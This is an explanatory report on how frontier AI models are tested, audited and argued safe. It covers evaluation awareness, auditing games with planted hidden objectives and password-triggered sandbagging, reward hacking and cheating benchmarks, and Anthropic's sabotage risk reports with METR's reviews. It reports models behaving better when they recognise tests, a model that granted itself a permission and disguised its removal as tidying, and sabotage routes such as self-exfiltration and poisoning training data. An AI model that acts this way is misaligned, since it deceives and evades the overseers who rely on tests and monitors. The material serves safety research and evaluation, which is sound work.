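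AISI had tested Astra for sabotage of safety research and found none. AISI may have been looking for more deliberate acts, but the contrast shows that a model can pass a relevant test and still cause the kind of problem the test was meant to rule out. The finding also matters for assessors who use AI agents to write tests or read transcripts, because that work is also safety research.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

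Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers and the driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the pollution controls fully during tests but let the cars emit far more nitrogen oxides on the road.

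Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving two Volkswagens and a BMW, mostly in California, with portable measuring equipment on board. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the roads. The engineers published the study in 2014 for the International Council on Clean Transportation. Regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation before it admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software.

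Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas nobody is known to have designed Astra to do worse work on safety research. Even so, just as repeating the laboratory test would not have caught the cars, repeating a test that a model can recognise may not catch the model. The road test worked because the testers could measure the same pollutant on the road as in the laboratory. The Gujarat back-checks also relied on measuring the same thing again, but assessors of AI models rarely have an agreed quantity to remeasure.

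### Realistic tests, replays and samples

Assessors can try to make their tests harder to recognise, for example by using real software and plausible user histories. As their simulations improve, models will also get better at finding mistakes in them. Researchers can also try to read or alter a model's internal representation of being tested, which requires white-box access.

Testers who replay real work don't have to invent a scenario. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

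The replays looked fairly realistic. When a judge model had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. But Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original work. Leaving out the tasks where either model showed awareness did not remove Astra's advantage over Sol.

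Another weakness of the comparison is that the monitor relied on the chain of thought, where OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor didn't detect. A replay also gives the model a conversation that it may not have written, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that a model might notice when someone has inserted or edited its earlier messages.

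Sampling from deployment is the closest equivalent to the road test. Assessors check a random selection of what the model did for real users, so the model has no artificial scenario to recognise. They need the developer's records, permission to read them and some way to judge each case. A random sample will usually miss very rare failures, just as 1,000 clean trials can't exclude a failure rate of 0.3%.

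Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce and co-wrote its study, objects that sampling cannot anticipate new problems. A sample from last month reflects last month's models and tasks, and the next model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of this kind. When staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw failures that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. Watching real use revealed the problems only after they had happened, but only a few people had access at the time. That is a good reason to begin sampling during a limited release and to keep looking for dangers that no sample has yet contained.

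### What makes a test valid

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) asks evaluators to state what claim a test is meant to support. To find out what a model can do, testers should give it the best tools and a generous budget. When AISI let a model use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, the model's performance on hacking tasks rose by up to 59%. To test safeguards, testers should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same.

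Evaluators should also check whether something other than the model's ability affected the score. A model may have seen the answers in training, refused to take part, sandbagged, or faced a task that nobody could solve. It may also have exploited a loophole in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After METR's staff read the transcripts and disqualified successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

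This is sensible advice, but a footnote leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning whether a model tends to misbehave. Pushing harder helps in a capability test, because one genuine success proves that the model has the ability, but in a test of tendencies it can make the situation less like real use. OpenAI kept revising one test until it tempted models to follow improper instructions on a message board. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and Astra in none. The test shows that Sol could be tempted, but the 52% rate is almost no guide to how often this would happen in real use.

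### Comparing models

Such a test can still show which of two models is more prone to misbehave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

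The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be sampling error. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so no developer could pick the ones that suited its model. The difference between 0.8% and 4.1% is less reliable, because a few different scenarios might reverse it. A model that is better at recognising tests could also get a lower rate without being more honest in ordinary use. This is a particular concern for GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI reported signs that it was aware of being tested.

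A second test suggests how much the results depend on the scenarios. The non-profit Center for AI Safety published CheatBench in October, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 11% of cases there, compared with 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. That was the lowest rate in CheatBench, where the next model cheated in 39% of cases, but four OpenAI models ranked above Claude in Gray Swan's test. Grok did badly in both, cheating in 78% of cases in CheatBench. A buyer can therefore be fairly confident that Grok cheats more than Claude, but can't rely on either test's figure for how often Claude will cheat.

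Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has ties to companies it ranks. It tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI and developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's models were among the worst for cheating, so that partnership doesn't seem to have led to a good score.

Even the lowest cheating rate may be too high for some uses. Gray Swan argues in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that developers should aim for a rate very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. If the 0.8% rate held in real use, an agent with 100 independent opportunities a day would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

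## Finding a planted hidden objective by looking inside the model

A behavioural test shows only what a model does, and a model that recognises the test may act differently with customers. An assessor with white-box access can also use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for signs of a goal that the model's answers don't reveal. But the assessor needs to know how often these methods find a hidden goal when there is one. Testing them on ordinary models can't establish this, because nobody knows which of those models have hidden goals.

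Researchers use auditing games to measure how well investigators can find hidden objectives. A red team trains a model to have a secret objective or habit, and the investigators, who may be people or AI agents, study the model without knowing what it is. The red team can then check their answer.

### Anthropic's 2025 game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which automatically grade a language model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, so an answer can score well without being good. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents that described such flaws, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned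 a general aim and not just a few specific habits. They then trained it to keep the aim secret.

Four teams investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included interpretability, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

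The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. But it is one failure by one team, and another team might have done better with the same access. The training data also contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. A developer whose model picked up a bad objective by accident would probably have no such documents.

### Features, probes and steering

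As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. For years most researchers thought that a single number rarely had a clear meaning of its own, because the network seemed to spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns to rewrite the list x as a sum of features:

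x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises the SAE both for inaccurate sums and for using many features at once, so only a few of its thousands of features are active on any word. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the passages where a feature is most active and give the feature a name, such as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". The name is a guess at what the passages have in common and may be wrong.

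An assessor uses a probe to look for one thing chosen in advance. They collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups. A high score on new text suggests that the model is in a state similar to the one the probe was built to detect. Probes take fewer resources to build than SAEs, but an SAE can reveal something nobody thought to look for.

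Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The assessor runs the model on contrasting prompts, takes the difference between the activations as a direction v, and adds a multiple of v to the activations as the model runs. Subtracting v suppresses whatever it represents. If the model then behaves differently, the direction affects the behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

Semantic search finds documents in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording. An assessor can use it only if the developer provides that data.

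### Agents as auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three AI agents, built in 2025, that can replay the same game from scratch as often as researchers like.

The first agent investigates a model using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It won the game devised by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and semantic search were the most important tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

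The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that researchers specify. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model, looking for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the investigator, so the 42% may overstate how well the investigator works. The company has since released an open-source replication of the game's model, which lets outsiders try their own methods on it.

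### A game with innocent models

A good auditor must also avoid accusing innocent models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team supplied two models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on capability tests, and three that were not, and investigators had to work out which were which. Each sandbagging model had a "password" that restored its full performance, which proved that it still had the ability.

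One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on most tests. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its password was a change in the indentation of its tool list from four spaces to two, which made it do better. To cause false alarms, the red team gave two of the innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third innocent model, Yew, was a weak model padded with layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was.

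The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each model that was not sandbagging, and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. The game's scoring rules probably led them to exaggerate their confidence in these wrong verdicts.

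On Cedar, the probes had suggested the right answer, with high scores for deception across many tests. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, partly because double negatives also triggered high scores on an innocent model. On Oak, the probes showed nothing useful, even after the game, when the researchers could compare Oak's activations with and without the password.

In a second phase the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught Cedar when training it on a single correct answer from a test sharply improved its scores. They also correctly cleared one innocent model but wrongly cleared Oak, and finished with two right out of five. They ran out of time to try this training on the hacking tasks, where it later raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Innocent models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case, so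 an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training mainly for removing sandbagging, since a developer who gets a model's best performance may not need to know why it did worse before.

The researchers tried SAEs only after the game. Both sandbagging models had some suspicious features, but so did the unaltered model the red team had made them from. The unaltered model's most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an investigator could easily have mistaken for evidence of sandbagging.

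Models that don't conceal their behaviour are much easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two innocent versions. An agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who reviewed the results correctly identified all five models within two hours, without internal tools. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of conversations.

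### AuditBench

A game with five models and one team of investigators can't provide a reliable detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got closer by planting 14 behaviours across 56 models, all based on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that displayed it and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

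An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was correct. The table gives some of the results. In the helper-model versions, another AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
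| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best methods looks inside the model, but they all need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. The five internal tools, including SAEs, helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from conversations. For these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

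This may partly explain why internal tools did so well in Anthropic's earlier game. The model in that game had also learned from documents.

Internal tools helped the agent find some hidden behaviours but not others. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 attempts.

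The agent often had the right evidence and still missed the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE surfaced features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this trick. Steering models towards honesty was misleading, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues measured only how well one small model used these tools. An expert could learn more from them, and a more capable agent might too.

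### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Developers have also used these tools on models with no planted objective, for example to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. If steering can suppress that recognition, the developer can rerun the test and compare the results.

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers found SAE features related to evaluations, which became more active over the later stages of training. They also derived directions from contrasting prompts, such as ones that called a scenario fictional or real. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says that suppressing these made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made it misbehave more. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the change at 0% to 8%.

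The review takes this as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 was faking good behaviour to get through the audit. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* agrees that internal recognition of tests influenced some of the model's behaviour, even when the model didn't mention being tested. But it argues that strategic deception isn't needed to explain this, since noticing a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. It also reports that Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and usually better, when this recognition was suppressed.

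On either explanation, the original result made the model look better than it would have if it had not recognised the test. However, the 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the scenarios were still artificial and steering can have side effects, as the false confessions in AuditBench show. The features that Anthropic identified also explained only a small part of why the model misbehaved on some occasions and not others.

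Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, reports that suppression made the model more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. These separate results are more useful to an outsider than a single score because they indicate which good results depended on the model recognising the test.

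Later reporting seems to have been less informative. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated audit. In 43% of them, internal evidence linked the model's recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the system card contains little or no estimate of how this recognition changed those choices. The 43% figure doesn't show whether the model would have behaved worse without it, or by how much.

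### Behaviour that nobody planted

Tools that look inside a model have also produced evidence about misbehaviour that nobody planted. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview that inserted code to give itself a permission it lacked, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Features that researchers had associated with "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. Another tool, which translates activations into sentences, produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for the action.

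A case like this has no known correct answer to check findings against. Someone reading only the transcript might also have suspected a cover-up, so it is hard to say how much the internal tools contributed.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found a way to score explanations of natural behaviour. They reasoned that a good explanation should help predict what happens when the prompt changes. In one example, the open-weight model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because the names of two parameters misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. An automated system searched for unexpected behaviours like this one and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

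The researchers then asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe activations in words. All three tools had helped investigators in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. This held for two target models and for predictors from three model families.

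This is the most direct evidence that success with planted behaviour may not carry over to natural behaviour. It isn't decisive, because the agents had to explain behaviour that was already visible in the transcript, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know what the behaviour is. Karvonen and colleagues, all of whom work at Anthropic or did the research on its fellowship programme, also point out that most of their examples were simple mistakes. More sophisticated conduct, such as deceiving a grader, may show up more clearly inside a model. They still think the tools are worth using, but would treat findings from them about the causes of behaviour as only suggestive until confirmed by experiment.

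### Readable neurons

Auditors' tools may improve if neural networks turn out to be easier to read than researchers had thought. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons, the network's basic units, mostly have understandable jobs. An International Business Times UK article about the essay reports a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. When each neuron's positive and negative activity were counted separately, about 90% of cases had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

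If this holds for the largest models, auditors might not need to train an SAE for each model they examine, though they would still need access to the weights. The investigators in the sandbagging game skipped SAEs because training them would have taken too long.

Naming neurons also doesn't rule out a hidden objective. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, worries it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. His example is a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could play a part in a dangerous plan when it is active together with another neuron. An auditor could understand each neuron separately and miss what they do as a group. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work an important update but thinks some of the reaction to it was excessive.

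### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that an audit detects 58% of them, the best rate in AuditBench, with no false positives. The audit clears 942 models, 42 of which have a hidden objective, so the chance that a cleared model has one falls from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit detects only 22%, as in AuditBench's hardest group, the chance falls only to 8%.

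False alarms make an audit even less informative. If an audit with the 58% detection rate also accuses half of the innocent models, a cleared model still has an 8.5% chance of having a hidden objective, and an accused model has only an 11.4% chance. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent knows there is something to find. The sandbagging game did test for them, and in its first phase the investigators accused all three innocent models. Taylor and colleagues warn that their game was too small to give reliable rates.

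These calculations also assume that natural objectives are as easy to find as planted ones. They might be harder to find, because a short burst of extra training can leave clear traces in a model's activations, while an objective that develops gradually might be more spread out. Or they might be easier, because red teams train their models specifically to hide the planted ones. A model trained to sandbag, like Cedar, doesn't have to work out when to underperform, whereas a model that started sandbagging without being trained to might reveal its plan in its chain of thought. Nobody knows which difference matters more, so the success rates from games could overstate or understate how often real audits would succeed.

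There is a good case for running auditing games. They provide a rate measured on planted objectives, which is more than most other methods offer. TRUSTe never measured how many bad sites it certified, and a developer that reports 1,000 clean trials usually can't say how many dangerous models would have passed them. Auditing games also let researchers discover that a method fails, as they did with steering towards honesty. But these benefits don't justify treating a clean audit of a real model as strong evidence that it has no hidden objective.

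A developer or regulator could also test the assessors by sometimes adding two models to those it sends them, one with a planted objective and one without, and not revealing which is which. Outsiders could judge the assessors' reliability better from their results on those models than from someone else's success rate in a game.

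## Safety cases: written arguments that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, based on many pieces of evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers usually have to combine many test and audit results because a single clean result is only partial evidence of safety. The safety case should show how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion and where the argument could fail.

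### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

Suppose the operator of an oil platform claims that everyone aboard could escape a gas fire. The argument is that the crew can reach the lifeboats in 8 minutes, while the walls around the escape route will resist fire for 30. The evidence is a set of timed drills and a laboratory test of the wall panels. One assumption is that no explosion damages the walls first. A regulator can ask whether the crew ever did the drill at night, or what happens if an explosion does damage the walls.

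Britain began licensing civil nuclear sites after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and operators have to justify the safety of their plants in writing. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit safety cases, and this became law in 1992. Railway operators had to write them from 1994, as the government privatised British Rail.

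Under the older approach, the government wrote detailed rules and inspectors checked whether companies followed them. An operator could obey every rule without considering how the whole platform might fail. A safety case makes the operator responsible for arguing that the system is safe enough, and an offshore operator can't start work until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

### How small doubts add up

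Suppose a claim depends on five steps, all of which must hold, and the author is 95% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

Suppose a safety case depends on five steps, each with a 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of these, 25%. If the steps aren't independent, confidence that all five hold can therefore be anywhere from 75%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if they only fail all together. With 20 independent steps, each with the same chance of failing, confidence would be only 36%.

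These figures measure confidence in the argument, which may differ from the chance that the system is safe. If the drills on the platform were timed inaccurately, the crew might still escape, but the operator would not have shown that they could.

Separate lines of argument can increase confidence if each is enough to support the claim without the other. If two independent lines each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If they instead share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and each still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, the chance that both are wrong is about 5.3%, so the second line adds much less confidence than an independent one would.

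### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that used it. The report describes itself as practice for obligations the company might later have under its scaling policy. A LessWrong post, *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called it the first time a model developer had made "something like a safety case".

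The top claim was that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model acting on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) did not put a number on this, because its staff did not understand the possible routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one. It supported the claim with three general arguments:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, and it had tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up.
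- It could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a harmless task and a secret harmful one, and it could not avoid mentioning the secret task in its chain of thought.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic had used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction to look for them, and it also monitored the model in use.

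Anthropic then applied these arguments to nine ways the model could lead to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of a later model. The argument that the model was unreliable was strongest for complicated plans, such as copying itself to an outside server and running there undetected. It was weaker for leaking company secrets, which would take one simple action. Anthropic considered leaks the hardest of the nine to rule out, but also the furthest from a catastrophe.

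The model could also easily do poor safety research on purpose, but it would have to do so very often to cause serious harm. Anthropic relied mainly on the model's apparent lack of motive and on people still taking part in all critical research. It thought such sabotage was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment. GPT-6 Astra did poorer work on safety research, which makes this kind of sabotage seem less hypothetical, although the poorer work is not known to be strategic.

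### What METR found in the pilot

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a review by an internal team and some of the underlying test data. METR also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had seen the model sandbagging during training. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately to compare the company's answers with what employees believed. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

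The checklist exposed a mistake in the report. The argument that the model couldn't hide its intentions depended partly on its chain of thought. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down and still act on them. Anthropic first told METR that the model had received a negligible amount of this kind of training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised the report and admitted to internal miscommunication. It had already moved away from this kind of training in newer models, and said that METR had helped speed up some of the changes.

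METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought the model might not need to write out its reasoning to behave badly. For example, recognising a test and behaving well in it could be simple enough to do without any visible reasoning. Anthropic had also cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training, as evidence that its abilities were limited. METR rejected this evidence because a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable.

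An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then corrected many of them, and the published version listed 3 significant problems and 9 minor ones.

### The case for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time it made four main claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the original version, and METR's second review assessed a revision Anthropic sent to METR on 3 March.

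| Anthropic's claim | Main evidence | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with consistent, dangerous goals | Experience with earlier models; a search for training tasks that might reward power-seeking | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Simulated scenarios, interpretability, trial use and outside testing | Agree | Agree |
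| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Mistakes on complex tasks; tests of secret sabotage; exercises with deliberately misaligned models | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Tests of hidden reasoning; a staff survey about its abilities | Agree | Agree |

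METR's uncertainty about the third claim matters because the second depends on it. If a model could hide dangerous goals, finding no evidence of them would mean little. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many of the scenarios were artificial, and wanted to know how that affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic had tried to suppress this recognition in most of its important tests, but METR did not think the evidence as a whole strongly supported the third claim.

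METR had also seen bad behaviour that made it doubt how much Anthropic's tests could catch. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it did not use identical methods to look for cheating in the two models. Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, a developer can treat each new incident as a minor exception.

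The staff survey was another weak point. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had initially said this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question at first, but METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Following up only with people who gave unwelcome answers would bias a survey even if nobody intended it.

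Anthropic's revision led METR to remove two significant problems and six minor ones. METR agreed with the overall conclusion in both reviews, but said its confidence was based partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

The value of that record depends on how hard people have looked for incidents. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in a cybersecurity incident in January. An earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts, and staff found them while collecting material for METR. The incident happened before the model's release, so it doesn't contradict what METR said about public use. But it does support the recommendation METR had made in its review of the pilot that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents.

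### Why inability arguments expire

Several of Anthropic's claims are inability arguments, which hold that a model can't do something harmful even if it or its user tries to. In 2024 Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and colleagues, some of them from what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, published a template for such an argument about cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways the model could help an attacker do serious damage. For each one, the developer chooses proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could help with the real attack. Testers then try to get the model to perform as well as it can on these tasks. If the model still fails, the developer argues that it can't add much to the danger.

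With this approach, the developer doesn't have to show that the model has good intentions or that its filters work, and the argument still applies if someone steals the weights. The argument can fail if the list omits an important kind of attack, if the testers don't bring out the model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms on the tests.

Once a model can do the proxy tasks, the developer can no longer use the inability argument. The model may still be safe, since the proxy tasks are meant to be easier than a real attack, but the developer needs another reason to think so. It might argue that its safeguards would stop an attacker or that the model would refuse to help, though both are usually harder to establish than failure on a test. The cyberattack template appeared in November 2024. By February 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "high" for cybersecurity risk, so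 it could hardly have relied on inability for that model.

An inability argument can stop being valid even if the model stays the same, because people find better ways to use the model. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably do hour-long software tasks if someone built a very expensive system around it, such as one that generated 1,000 attempts and chose the most common answer.

Anthropic recognised this problem and listed findings that would cast doubt on its case for Opus 4.6. One was a score above 60% on its test of secret sabotage, where Opus 4.6 had scored 18%. Another was that a new model could do much more of its reasoning outside readable text. The pilot had included the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. METR wanted Anthropic to restore that condition because other developers' safeguards might be weaker.

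When the pilot case came out, it covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but not Anthropic's latest models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The later case also weakened quickly. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than previous releases. In the pilot, it had called the model's lack of motive a strong reason not to expect deliberately poor safety research. For Mythos Preview it called this a moderate reason, and its estimate of the possible delay to an experiment rose from triple to quadruple.

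Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors made Mythos Preview significantly dangerous, but said the same standard of work wouldn't be good enough for more capable models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic hasn't published numerical definitions for these ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the risk rose from one rating to the next.

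By August the company was also less sure about the risk from models that automate AI research. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it still called this risk low, but its best tests could no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a completed safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence.

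Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the government appointed to investigate, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The safety case had been the best opportunity to find this flaw in the aircraft's design. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed.

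BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but presented the work to its customer as complete. The ministry's project team failed to check it properly. QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports. Every organisation had a finished document or a signature to show, but nobody had seriously tried to prove the case wrong.

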